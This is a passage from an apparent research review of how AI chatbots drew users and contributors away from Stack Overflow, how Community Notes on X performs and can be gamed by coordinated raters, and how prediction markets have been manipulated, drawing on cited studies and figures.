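The moderators' December 2022 ban on ChatGPT's answers was very popular with other users. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that it received a net 5,249 upvotes, the highest score ever on the forum where users discuss how to run Stack Overflow and its sister sites.

In 2023 the company overturned the ban without consulting the moderators. In June they went on strike, and 125 of them signed a letter saying they would stop closing posts and handling users' reports of bad content. Reports piled up and fewer questions were closed until the strike ended on August 2.

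Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* cites the strike and the policy changes as reasons not to attribute the whole fall after 2022 to AI. These may well have driven away some contributors, but a two-month strike is unlikely to explain why the number of questions halved in 2024 and fell by another 73% in 2025. The lull in closures didn't bring askers back either, though people who had given up on the site would hardly have noticed it.

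Relations between the company and its contributors worsened when it began selling AI developers access to the archive. Its announcement of a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024 received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes. Some users deleted their own answers or replaced them with gibberish, and moderators restored many of them. One contributor complained that "we are literally curating Google's data set for free". Scholtz and colleagues found that nearly all the comments they coded as being about credit and payment were negative. People who are angry about an announcement are more likely to comment on it, so we can't infer from this what most contributors thought.

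### How AI answers divert contributors

Programmers with problems to solve filter the answers on Stack Overflow. A programmer posts a problem, and regulars answer, partly because others will see and upvote what they write. Later visitors with the same problem find the thread through a search engine, test the answers, and vote or comment. Some return with their own questions, and a few eventually become regulars.

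A chatbot trained on the archive can interrupt this sequence at the start just by giving a good enough answer faster than a stranger would. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of developers said they ask an AI when they need an answer, and 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions. Another 16% said they visit more often to check AI answers, but checking an answer against an old thread adds nothing to the archive unless the reader votes or comments.

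The easy questions mattered because they brought in most of the visitors. With fewer visitors, each answer gets less attention, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest is one reason experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking. Hard questions then wait longer for a reply, which gives the people who ask them a reason to leave too. The site could therefore have lost its novel questions even if AI had never learned to answer them. But AI has also become far better at programming since 2023, and question counts alone can't separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of losing visitors.

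SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's launch, with little change among committed regulars. English Wikipedia's retention of newcomers fell about as steeply in 2006–07, when patrollers were rejecting more of their edits. On Stack Exchange, newcomers could solve their next problem with AI instead of coming back. The kind of newcomer may also have changed, if those who still came had only a single problem that AI could not solve.

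There is conflicting evidence about the experts. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. If both studies are right, Stack Overflow had the worse problem, because it was losing the people who could answer the hard questions that remained.

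Wikipedia has also lost human page views, but its editors can improve an article without waiting for a reader to ask a question.

### What replaces the public record

Programmers can check a chatbot's code by running it, so losing voters matters less than it would for news or medicine. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. But the result of the check usually stays in a private conversation. An old Stack Overflow thread had a date, rival answers and perhaps a comment from someone for whom the solution had failed in version 3. As KIberblick notes, five colleagues may now ask an AI the same question, get five slightly different answers and never learn what the others found.

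AI companies can learn from these conversations, but outsiders cannot read or correct them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this gives the leading companies an advantage over new competitors and may leave future models short of public training data. But coding models have kept improving as Stack Overflow questions dwindled. These models can also learn from documentation and public code, and test the code they write. Documentation mostly describes how software should behave, however, whereas much of Stack Overflow's archive records problems people ran into.

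Some of the public record may continue elsewhere. Many open-source projects answer questions on their own forums or on GitHub, where anyone can read the replies, but the answers are scattered across thousands of places with no shared voting system. Stack Overflow also sells a product called Stack Internal, which collects and checks a company's own knowledge for its staff and AI agents, not for the public.

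The nearest replacement may be Stack Overflow for Agents, a service now in beta. AI agents use it to share what they have learned and verify one another's solutions, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). Agents that run the code before approving it could rebuild part of the record without people asking questions. But agents based on the same model may approve the same mistakes if they only read the code.

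## Community Notes with human contributors: effect, delay and coordinated rating

Unlike Stack Overflow, which ran short of questions, Community Notes is short of ratings. Contributors had written 2.75 million notes by June 2026. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data up to that month, reports that X has shown only 9.4% of the notes written since the start of 2024. Raters rejected about 3.5%, and the other 87.1% are at Needs More Ratings. The notes that X shows slow the spread of a post, but they usually appear after most of the spread has happened.

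### What a shown note does to a post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compares each post that displayed a note with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other posts that had spread in much the same way until the note appeared. Simply comparing posts with and without shown notes would mislead, because raters agree more readily about some kinds of post, and those may spread differently even without a note. Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when X attaches a note and gains 100 more over the next two days. If a mix of posts that also stood at 1,000 gained 200, the estimate is that the note halved the growth.

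The researchers followed 40,078 posts on which somebody had proposed a note between March and June 2023, and recorded their reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. X showed a note on 6,757 of the posts, and the rest supplied the controls. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than their controls. X kept circulating the posts, so many people still saw them.

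The effect on a post's totals is much smaller, with 11.6% fewer reposts, 13.3% fewer likes and 5.5% fewer views. The average post ended with 1,975 reposts instead of the estimated 2,234 it would have had without a note. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

Notes also shortened the chains of reposts from one person to the next, even compared with controls that gained a similar number of reposts. This would happen if a note influences strangers more than the author's own followers, who may share the author's views or feel some loyalty.

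The choice of controls may have biased the results, because the controls were posts whose notes had failed. Some of those notes may have failed because the post was accurate, and accurate posts may keep spreading for longer. But the results changed little when Slaughter and colleagues used only controls whose notes had scored high. When they treated each note as if it had arrived an hour early, they found no effect in that hour, as expected if the controls were sound. Another team used a different method and estimated that notes reduced reposts by 46% to 55% in the same months.

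In X's own randomised test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. A note can reduce a post's total spread by more than this, because each repost it prevents also prevents the reposts that would have followed.

Speed makes the biggest difference. Slaughter and colleagues sorted the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear:

| Time from post to shown note | Change in reposts gained after the note | Change in total reposts |
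|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

In the slowest group, notes seem to have renewed interest in old posts: views grew by 13.6% more than in the controls, and replies by 27.0% more. The comparison between groups shows only a correlation. Raters may agree fastest about the crudest fakes, and people may also stop sharing those soonest.

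*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that the programme's expansion had no statistically significant effect on retweets or likes of misleading posts. Engagement with these posts fell, but it fell in parallel on posts that contributors had judged not misleading. The study suggests that late notes may explain part of the result, since a note can do little to reduce engagement after a post's most viral hours.

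The two findings are compatible. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, X showed a note on about one in six of the posts where someone had proposed one. If those posts were as popular as the rest, cutting their reposts by 11.6% would reduce reposts across the whole sample by only about 2%. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss a change that small.

Slowing a post's spread is useful only if the note attached to it is accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. This is good evidence for a subject with a large medical literature, but weaker evidence for notes on immigration or elections, where professionals might disagree.

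### How long notes take and how many posts they reach

A note can be late because nobody has written it yet or because raters have not yet agreed on it. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports a median wait of 9.7 hours before anyone writes a note. By then, 99.4% of the misleading posts in the study had received a reply that disputed them, typically within about six minutes. But most people who see the post won't see that reply, and no filter has checked whether it is correct.

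For health posts, the wait for a first note is about as long as the subsequent wait for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) gives medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the first wait, depending on whether the post contained text, images or video, and 6.4 to 7.3 hours for the second. These medians cover only the 6,336 notes, out of 48,295, that got a verdict. X showed 4,874 of those 6,336 notes, or 10.1% of all the health notes.

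*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which examined 30,791 English-language health notes written up to August 2025, found a longer median delay of 17.6 hours before a note received a verdict. A note that appeared that long after the post would be in the group where Slaughter and colleagues found a 12.3% cut in total reposts. Truong and colleagues cite a still longer average of 26 hours across all subjects, though some very late notes probably push it up.

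Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note had one shown to users between January 2021 and January 2025, according to figures Truong and colleagues cite. They also mention a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note available never had that note shown. Meta's version has a similar problem, with about 6% of its notes published.

### Too few raters, or raters from only one side

About 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month, and about 605,000 write or rate notes. Most raters do very little. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the busiest 10% of raters give 61.5% of all ratings, and the busiest 1% give 23.1%.

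A good note with too few ratings can stay hidden because a penalty pulls its score towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reads X's current system as applying a much stronger penalty than the 2022 formula suggests, equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. With that penalty, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the required score of 0.40, and a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.5 needs 36.

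Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that were stuck at Needs More Ratings and had failed only the score test. About a third of them, 178,783, had ratings that were good enough on average but too few. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third. Raters mostly see a note when its post appears in their feed, so the ratings stop when people lose interest in the post.

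Some of these notes would have failed with more ratings. If thousands of mediocre notes each get five ratings, a few will get five good ones by luck, and the penalty exists to keep such notes from passing. The number of good notes that X failed to show is therefore probably lower than 178,783.

More ratings of the same kind would not be enough for the other two thirds. Some of these notes are weak, and others have strong support from only one camp. X could help the notes with too few ratings by recruiting more raters of any kind, but the one-sided notes need raters from the other camp.

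Andreou and Sirivianos found the clearest cases of a shortage of ratings in small language communities. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes in their data, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek rate to 11.7% and the Korean rate from 14.2% to 22.8%. Publication may itself cause part of the difference in ratings, because a note collects more ratings once everyone can see it. The rate for Hindi stayed below the overall rate even after the adjustment, so a lack of ratings doesn't explain every gap.

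*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared how hard claims were to check with the reasons raters gave for their verdicts on notes. On harder claims, raters were slightly more likely to fault the note for missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect, biased or badly sourced. The title implies that the raters were at fault, but the notes may have been incomplete, since it is hard to answer a complicated claim fully in two sentences.

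A note that raters never approve can also do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts how, in October 2025, an AI account drafted a note saying that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was recent. Raters never approved the note, so the filter worked as intended. But contributors can see drafts, and the error reached a large audience after screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

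### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposed in November 2026 that X should show a note if the note's ratings are at least as strong as those of notes already shown. The rule divides raters into the two camps that the bridging model infers. For each camp, it adds up the support for the note and the opposition to it, and counts the raters and how many of them are far from the centre. It then compares these eight figures with those of earlier notes.

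To match an earlier note, a new one must have at least as much support and at least as many raters in each camp, and no more opposition from either. If the earlier note had support of 4 from one camp and 3 from the other, a new note with 5 and 3 would match it, provided it also met the conditions on raters and opposition. A new note with 12 and 2 would not, because extra support in one camp does not make up for weaker support in the other.

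X would show a note that meets four conditions:

1. It matches at least five notes that X has already shown.
2. No note that X has rejected has ratings at least as strong on all eight figures.
3. Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the other conditions after one more strongly negative rating from either camp.

The rule compares a note with earlier ones only on how broadly and firmly raters supported them, regardless of topic. A note on vaccines can therefore qualify by matching five notes on football transfers.

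Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using earlier notes as precedents. X had shown 91,670 of the tested notes. The rule would have added 35,945, an increase of 39%, raising the share of notes shown from 10.7% to 14.9%. For notes that both systems would show, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. The mean was higher, at 9.3 hours, because X's system takes a very long time to show some notes.

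X seldom rates any note Not Helpful, so it is a poor measure of error that only 31 of the added notes, fewer than one in a thousand, later received that rating. A better test uses the ratings X collects by occasionally showing contributors randomly chosen notes, because these don't come only from people who happened to see the post. In this sample, 85.8% of the ratings of the added notes were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for the notes X had shown. The notes that X had shown but the rule would have left out did about as well as the added notes, at 86.5%.

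The rule could match X's quality if X waited to apply it until a note's status becomes final, two weeks after someone writes the note. It would then add 22,351 notes with a helpful share of 91.0%, but by that point hardly anyone is still sharing the post.

X already moved in this direction in late 2025, when it added a second scoring model that can approve notes with fewer ratings. In one comparison, Laprevotte loosened an approximate copy of that model until it added about as many notes as the precedent rule. Random raters slightly preferred the notes that only the loosened model added, so X might gain as much by adjusting its existing model as by adopting the precedent rule. None of these tests measured whether the extra notes were true, and a replay of old ratings can't show how raters would have reacted once a note was public.

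### Do writers stay?

Low publication rates might also drive away note writers. Community Notes had fewer than 1,000 active writers a month for most of its first two years, more than 20,000 by the end of 2023 and about 40,000 in the second half of 2024, by which time X had opened it to the whole world. Since then it has depended on keeping the writers it attracts. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Just 1% of writers wrote 36% of the notes rated helpful since 2024.

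Mantzarlis and his co-authors tested whether having a first note published encourages people to write more. They used regression discontinuity, which here compares writers whose first notes scored just above and just below the publication cut-off of 0.40. A note that scores 0.42 is hardly better than one that scores 0.38, but X shows only the first. If the writers are otherwise similar, any jump at the cut-off in how many write again should come from publication.

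In 2025 the online publication Indicator reported that having a first note published made writers 5% more likely to write a second, and Laprevotte still cites publication as a strong incentive. The updated analysis is less certain. About 69% of writers whose first note fell just below the publication cut-off wrote another. Publication raised this by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 3.3 points to an increase of 23.5. A simpler version of the analysis estimated an increase of about 3 points, which was also not statistically significant.

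The estimate is so imprecise partly because notes' scores change over time. The researchers could calculate only each note's final score, and some notes that ended below 0.40 had been visible for a while. The test also covers only writers whose first note came close to passing, so it can't show how people react when hardly anyone rates their note, which is more common.

Even if this effect is real, it is too small to explain why fewer newcomers stay. The share of notes shown fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. If publication raises the chance of a second note by 9.6 points, that fall would lower the share of newcomers who write again by about half a point. Indicator reports that the share who wrote again within four months fell by 13 points, from 67% of January 2024 newcomers to 54% of February 2025 newcomers. Having several notes go unpublished could discourage newcomers more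 than having one go unpublished, but nobody has measured this.

A technical failure in May 2025 briefly left no notes visible on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Some of those who kept contributing may not have noticed the failure.

Some of them may write mainly to argue with opponents. Earlier research that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite found that contributors tend to correct people they disagree with politically. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes lean towards the writer's own camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Contributors also write notes arguing that a post needs no note. X never shows these to the public, so their writers can only be addressing other contributors. The few prolific writers Mantzarlis spoke to said they wanted to make the internet a slightly better place. These motives can coexist, and a partisan can write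 an accurate note, but a project that depends on partisans needs enough of them on each side.

Community Notes may also be losing people to AI, as Stack Overflow did. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study that found less activity on Community Notes after X introduced its chatbot Grok, which users can ask to check a post.

### Coordinated rating and the defences against it

Most notes get so few ratings that a coordinated group can have a large influence. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who jointly marked down helpful notes of one political leaning. A group of 5–20% of all raters could keep nearly all the targeted notes from appearing. The share needed depended on how polarised the other raters were and which notes those others chose to rate. Notes of the opposite leaning were unaffected, so users who saw only those would have noticed nothing wrong.

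Five percent of the 605,000 people who write or rate notes in a month would be about 30,000, so suppressing a whole category of notes would take a large campaign. Blocking a single note would take far fewer people. The simulation covered the core of the algorithm but not all of X's other protections. It also does not estimate how many raters actually coordinate, because the public data do not show their intentions.

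Groups may also try to get bad notes shown. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, found with production data that coordinated raters could push some lower-quality notes over the threshold for being shown. It also reported that X had since added protections.

Some defences make it harder to build a group. Contributors need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). X also looks for accounts that habitually rate the same notes together, and briefly holds back newly approved notes to collect more ratings.

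Random sampling offers a different defence against coordinated rating, because members of a group can all seek out the same note but can't choose which notes X shows them at random. If they make up 5% of contributors, they should make up about 5% of a random sample, even if they supplied half of the note's ordinary ratings. X can therefore filter out notes whose support disappears in the sample, or notice when a note with many negative ratings does well there. X already uses these ratings in its scoring, but getting enough of them is difficult. In one set of 11,498 notes that Laprevotte examined, only 635 had at least three ratings from the random sample.

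Goyal and colleagues instead give less weight to raters whose past ratings don't follow the estimated quality of notes. To test this method against manipulation, they added simulated group attacks to real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The scores of the targeted notes moved 8–39% less than under the standard model. The method helped least against the smallest groups and most against fairly large ones.

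The researchers also tested the method on simulated ratings, where they knew which raters were honest. When they picked one good and one bad rater at random, the method gave the good one more weight about 95% of the time. When half of the raters were bad, its error in estimating note quality was 37% lower than the standard model's. These bad raters were easy to recognise because they rated by party, at random, or always the same way. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the damage from coordinated groups but does not prevent it, and that tying influence to reputation gives people a reason to manipulate their reputations.

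Measures to reduce delay can weaken these defences. Laprevotte's simulations suggest that publishing by precedent would make it harder for a group to suppress good notes but easier to push through bad ones, because a note needs less support to appear. A stricter version of the rule reduces this risk, but it adds 19,927 notes rather than 35,945 and cuts the median time saved from 0.9 hours to about ten minutes.

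## Prediction markets: price experiments and trading records

Traders on a prediction market lose money when they bet on the wrong outcome, while raters on Community Notes lose nothing when they approve a bad note. Having money at stake gives traders a reason to be careful, but also a reason to manipulate the price or the outcome if they can profit from it.

### Which markets lasted

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, describe an early prediction market in New York, where people bet on elections from 1880 to 1944. The betting was legally doubtful for much of that period. A 1908 state law, aimed mainly at horse racing, reduced it for a few years, after which the betting revived. In 1916 people bet $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the election campaigns spent.

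The University of Iowa's business college has run a much smaller market, the Iowa Electronic Markets, for research since 1988. Traders may stake between $5 and $500. In 2000, its presidential election markets had about a thousand active traders and $167,000 in trading volume. A market of this size costs little to run, and American regulators tolerated it.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, did not tolerate Intrade, a commercial site in Dublin with many American customers. It sued Intrade in November 2012, and Intrade told its American customers to close their accounts. In March 2013 Intrade stopped all trading, citing irregularities in its finances. Its prices had made Barack Obama, who won, the favourite on the eve of the 2012 election, so bad forecasting was not the reason it closed.

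Kalshi opened in 2021 as an exchange regulated by the CFTC, and it won a court case in 2024 that allowed it to list contracts on American elections. Polymarket started in 2020 and records its trades on a public blockchain. It paid a penalty to the CFTC in 2022 and shut out Americans until late 2025, when it returned to the United States through a regulated exchange. Legal permission therefore explains survival better than accuracy does. Polymarket's position may still be insecure. In November 2026 it reported annualized revenue of $1.8 billion, while CNBC reported a federal investigation into the company, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

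### Is volume evidence of knowledge?

Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). The investment firm a16z crypto estimates that trading across the whole industry was higher in October 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Kalshi is the largest platform, with 80.5% of trading in one week of September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

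The October figure is notional volume, which counts every contract at its full payout. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 10 cents adds $1,000 to the total but spends only $100.

Very little of this money is on elections. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde 2026) counts $2.7 billion traded on the midterms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections and about $3 billion so far on 2028. Even if all the midterm trading had taken place in October, it would have been about 2% of that month's total. The two sources may count volume differently, but that could hardly explain such a wide gap.

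Sport accounted for the large majority of Kalshi's trading in late 2025. Crypto is smaller but growing fast, and Kalshi's crypto contracts first passed $1 billion in a month in March 2026. On Polymarket, one series of contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise in the next five minutes attracted about $1.75 billion in notional volume in eight weeks. Hardly anyone needs a five-minute forecast of Bitcoin, so the volume is better evidence of demand for betting than of useful knowledge. Most customers "just wanna gamble", according to *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing* (Gouker and Ramsey, 2026), published in the industry newsletter *The Event Horizon*.

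Some of the volume is wash trading, in which someone trades with their own accounts or with a partner, raising the volume without anyone taking a risk. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about 25% of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. They looked for accounts that traded mostly with one another and quickly closed their positions, a pattern that suggests wash trading but doesn't prove who owned the accounts. A likely motive was the hope that Polymarket would one day reward its busiest users with its own cryptocurrency. In New York, too, partners placed sham bets with each other so that newspapers would report the odds.

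Gamblers can still improve a market, because their losses reward better-informed traders. Dai and colleagues cite several recent studies finding that a small group of sophisticated traders on Polymarket and Kalshi made most of the gains at the expense of ordinary customers. The evidence is mixed on whether the resulting prices are accurate.

The New York odds picked the right side about 79% of the time. They were too close to 50%, since candidates with odds above 70% almost always won and those below 30% almost always lost. Research that Rhode and Strumpf cite found that the Iowa markets typically forecast better than polls. A 2026 study of Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics supported the view that such prices are about as accurate as expert forecasts.

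Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University compared prediction markets using more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 election campaign. They found that 93% of the contracts on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt limited traders to $850 per contract and had far less money in its markets than Polymarket. The platforms listed different questions, so PredictIt's may have been easier, but the result doesn't support the idea that more money means better forecasts.

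### Experiments with manipulators

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Participants traded an asset of uncertain value, and each had only part of the information about it. In some markets the experimenters also paid some traders to push the price up. The other traders knew this and changed the prices they would accept, and the market stayed as accurate as it was without manipulators.

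Porter later obtained the opposite result in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), where the manipulators had plenty of money and no reason to care about anything but the price. These manipulators could destroy the market's ability to combine information and mislead people who relied on it for forecasts. The difference fits the theory that informed traders can correct a price only if they have enough money to outweigh the manipulator.

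Manipulators may do harm even when market prices are accurate. In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers made decisions using market prices. They relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone had a similar effect and led to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the market.

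Laboratory markets are small and short-lived, so Rhode and Strumpf looked at real ones. In New York they found newspaper reports of 19 alleged attempts to manipulate the odds and 27 alleged sham bets or bluffs. After the alleged manipulations, the odds in presidential races moved by 2 to 12 percentage points, then returned to their earlier range within days. Across all races, including local ones, shifts in favour of Democrats had not completely faded after five days. The newspapers could only report attempts that somebody noticed, so this record may leave out the most successful ones.

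The price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election suddenly crashed twice in 2004 on TradeSports, a sister site of Intrade. On October 15, a single trader's sales took the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. It returned to its normal range about three minutes after the selling stopped. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from a smaller crash in September.

The October trader had put in about $20,000 and would have lost over a tenth of it by buying the shares back at once. But *The Wall Street Journal* covered the crash, and a full-page advertisement there cost about $200,000. If the trader wanted to publicize the idea that Bush was losing, the attack may have been cheaper than buying an advertisement.

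Outsiders can't know what a suspected manipulator wanted, or what the price would have been without their trades. One of the two authors therefore made 11 planned trades on the Iowa markets in 2000, worth $3,116 in total, or about 2% of all trading. The author used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. Most trades took place late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price was most likely to last.

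The trades raised the return on the chosen contract by about 4% in the first half hour. Half of that increase disappeared within two hours and all of it within 12. Iowa also had two linked markets, one on who would get the most votes and one on each party's vote share. When the experimenter traded in only one, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests that other traders did not treat the trades as news.

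Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. The table shows how the gap between the "yes" and "no" groups changed.

| Time after the trade | Gap in average price | Share of the shift undone |
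|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Manifold's play money might explain why traders did not bother to correct the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this in late 2024, when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved the prices in 110 of these markets by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 each. The gap again shrank but was still visible on every day they measured. Prices may have recovered faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. The follow-up ended early because Manifold closed the cash markets in February 2025, five months after announcing them.

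### Why the results differ

When a price falls 44 points in three minutes with no news, traders rush to buy because the fall looks like a mistake or an attack. They are less likely to correct a five-point shift, which looks like somebody's honest opinion. If a market on a ceasefire moves from 40% to 45%, few people have good enough reasons for 40% to bet against the change.

Traders also need evidence besides the price to recognize that it is wrong. In presidential markets they had polls, or at least long experience of the parties' supporters, and in Iowa they had the linked market. On Manifold, prices recovered by 47% in a week if the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, and by 23% if it did not. The difference is only weakly significant, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

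The number of traders also matters. The average Manifold market in the experiment had just 27. Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the shift within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the shift remained.

With 11 trades in two linked markets, the Iowa experiment had almost no chance of detecting a lasting shift as small as half a point. Half the initial change remained after two hours, but by then it was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

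It is hard to say how long a five-point shift would last on Polymarket or Kalshi. The Manifold results suggest that busier markets recover faster. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a shift might last longer in a market with a lot of money in it, since a trader would have to spend more to undo it and other people might take such an expensive bet as a sign of inside information.

### When traders can move the outcome

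In all these cases, manipulators could change the price of a contract but had little influence over what it would pay. With Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, traders can try to influence the payout too. The contract pays one dollar if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of five minutes as at the start, so someone who holds cheap "up" shares can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push its price high enough for the shares to pay.

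Dai and colleagues studied 16,073 of these contracts, from their launch on February 12, 2026, to April 8. In a typical five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket, while $3.15 million in Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. A manipulator only had to push Bitcoin's price past its starting value at the right moment, and the price typically changed by less than 0.07% in five minutes, so a small push could be enough even in this much larger market.

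After the launch, one-sided trading on Binance in the final ten seconds rose by 50% relative to the rest of the five minutes. The rise was about 3.9 times as large when Polymarket's odds were close to even, when a small push is most likely to decide the result. Within the next ten seconds, Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its last-second move in the close contests and about a tenth in the others. A move caused by news would not normally reverse. Most of the move lasted at least ten seconds, though, so some of the late trading may have reflected real information.

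The researchers classified the 10% of contracts with the most unusual final burst as manipulated. When a burst went against a side with odds of at least 90%, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal contracts. A manipulator who buys 10,000 shares in the underdog at five cents each spends $500. If the underdog wins 34% of the time, the shares pay $3,400 on average, less any loss on the Bitcoin.

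Hedging by market makers, who offer to both buy and sell shares, doesn't explain bursts against a near-certain winner. Market makers might also trade Bitcoin to protect themselves against losses, but when one side is almost sure to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of the shares, so they have little reason to hedge.

Only 821 of about 243,000 accounts met the researchers' definition of a manipulator. These accounts gained $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers $0.6 million. The definition required an account to make at least $2,000 on at least five of those contracts, so it will have included some people who were merely lucky. The same accounts broke even on other contracts, but this does not rule out luck, because lucky traders would do so too. The $8.2 million is before exchange fees and the cost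 of moving Bitcoin.

Comparing contracts with different rules avoids this problem. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled the same way, the final burst was only about 7%, and Bitcoin's price showed no detectable reversal. Bitcoin has more time in fifteen minutes to move well away from its starting price, so a last-second push seldom changes the result.

Dai and colleagues posted their study on June 30, and a month later Polymarket announced a change to the rule. From August 14, it settled the five-minute contract on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. The final burst fell from 30% to 13%, and bursts against the favourite no longer succeeded more often than expected by chance. Dai and colleagues could trace the accounts because Polymarket's trades are public. On a conventional exchange, only the operator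 and its regulator could have done so.

A market can therefore attract well-informed traders and still fail if some of them control the event that settles it. Such a failure need not take much money. In October 2025, people bet on which words Coinbase, a crypto company, would use in a call with investors. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets, then read out the remaining words.

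### Who decides what happened

Anyone can look up Bitcoin's price, but many other contracts depend on wording, and traders can misread even a clear rule. Iowa's contract on the winner of the 2000 election paid out on the popular vote. When television networks declared that Bush had won the Electoral College, traders bid his shares up to nearly a dollar, as if the contract paid out on that result, although he was about to lose the popular vote. The price did not correct until the next day.

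A vague rule leaves the answer to whoever settles the contract. In 2025 Polymarket listed a contract on whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. It was to pay "yes" if photographs or video showed him in one, according to a consensus of credible reporting. The dispute went as follows:

1. On June 24 Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit.
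2. A user proposed "yes" as the answer and put up a deposit, as the rules allowed anyone to do.
3. Other users objected, on the grounds that it was not a suit or that reporters did not agree that it was.
4. The question went to the owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote on disputed contracts. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they commit.
5. In early July the contract settled as "no", and everyone who had bought "yes" lost their stake.

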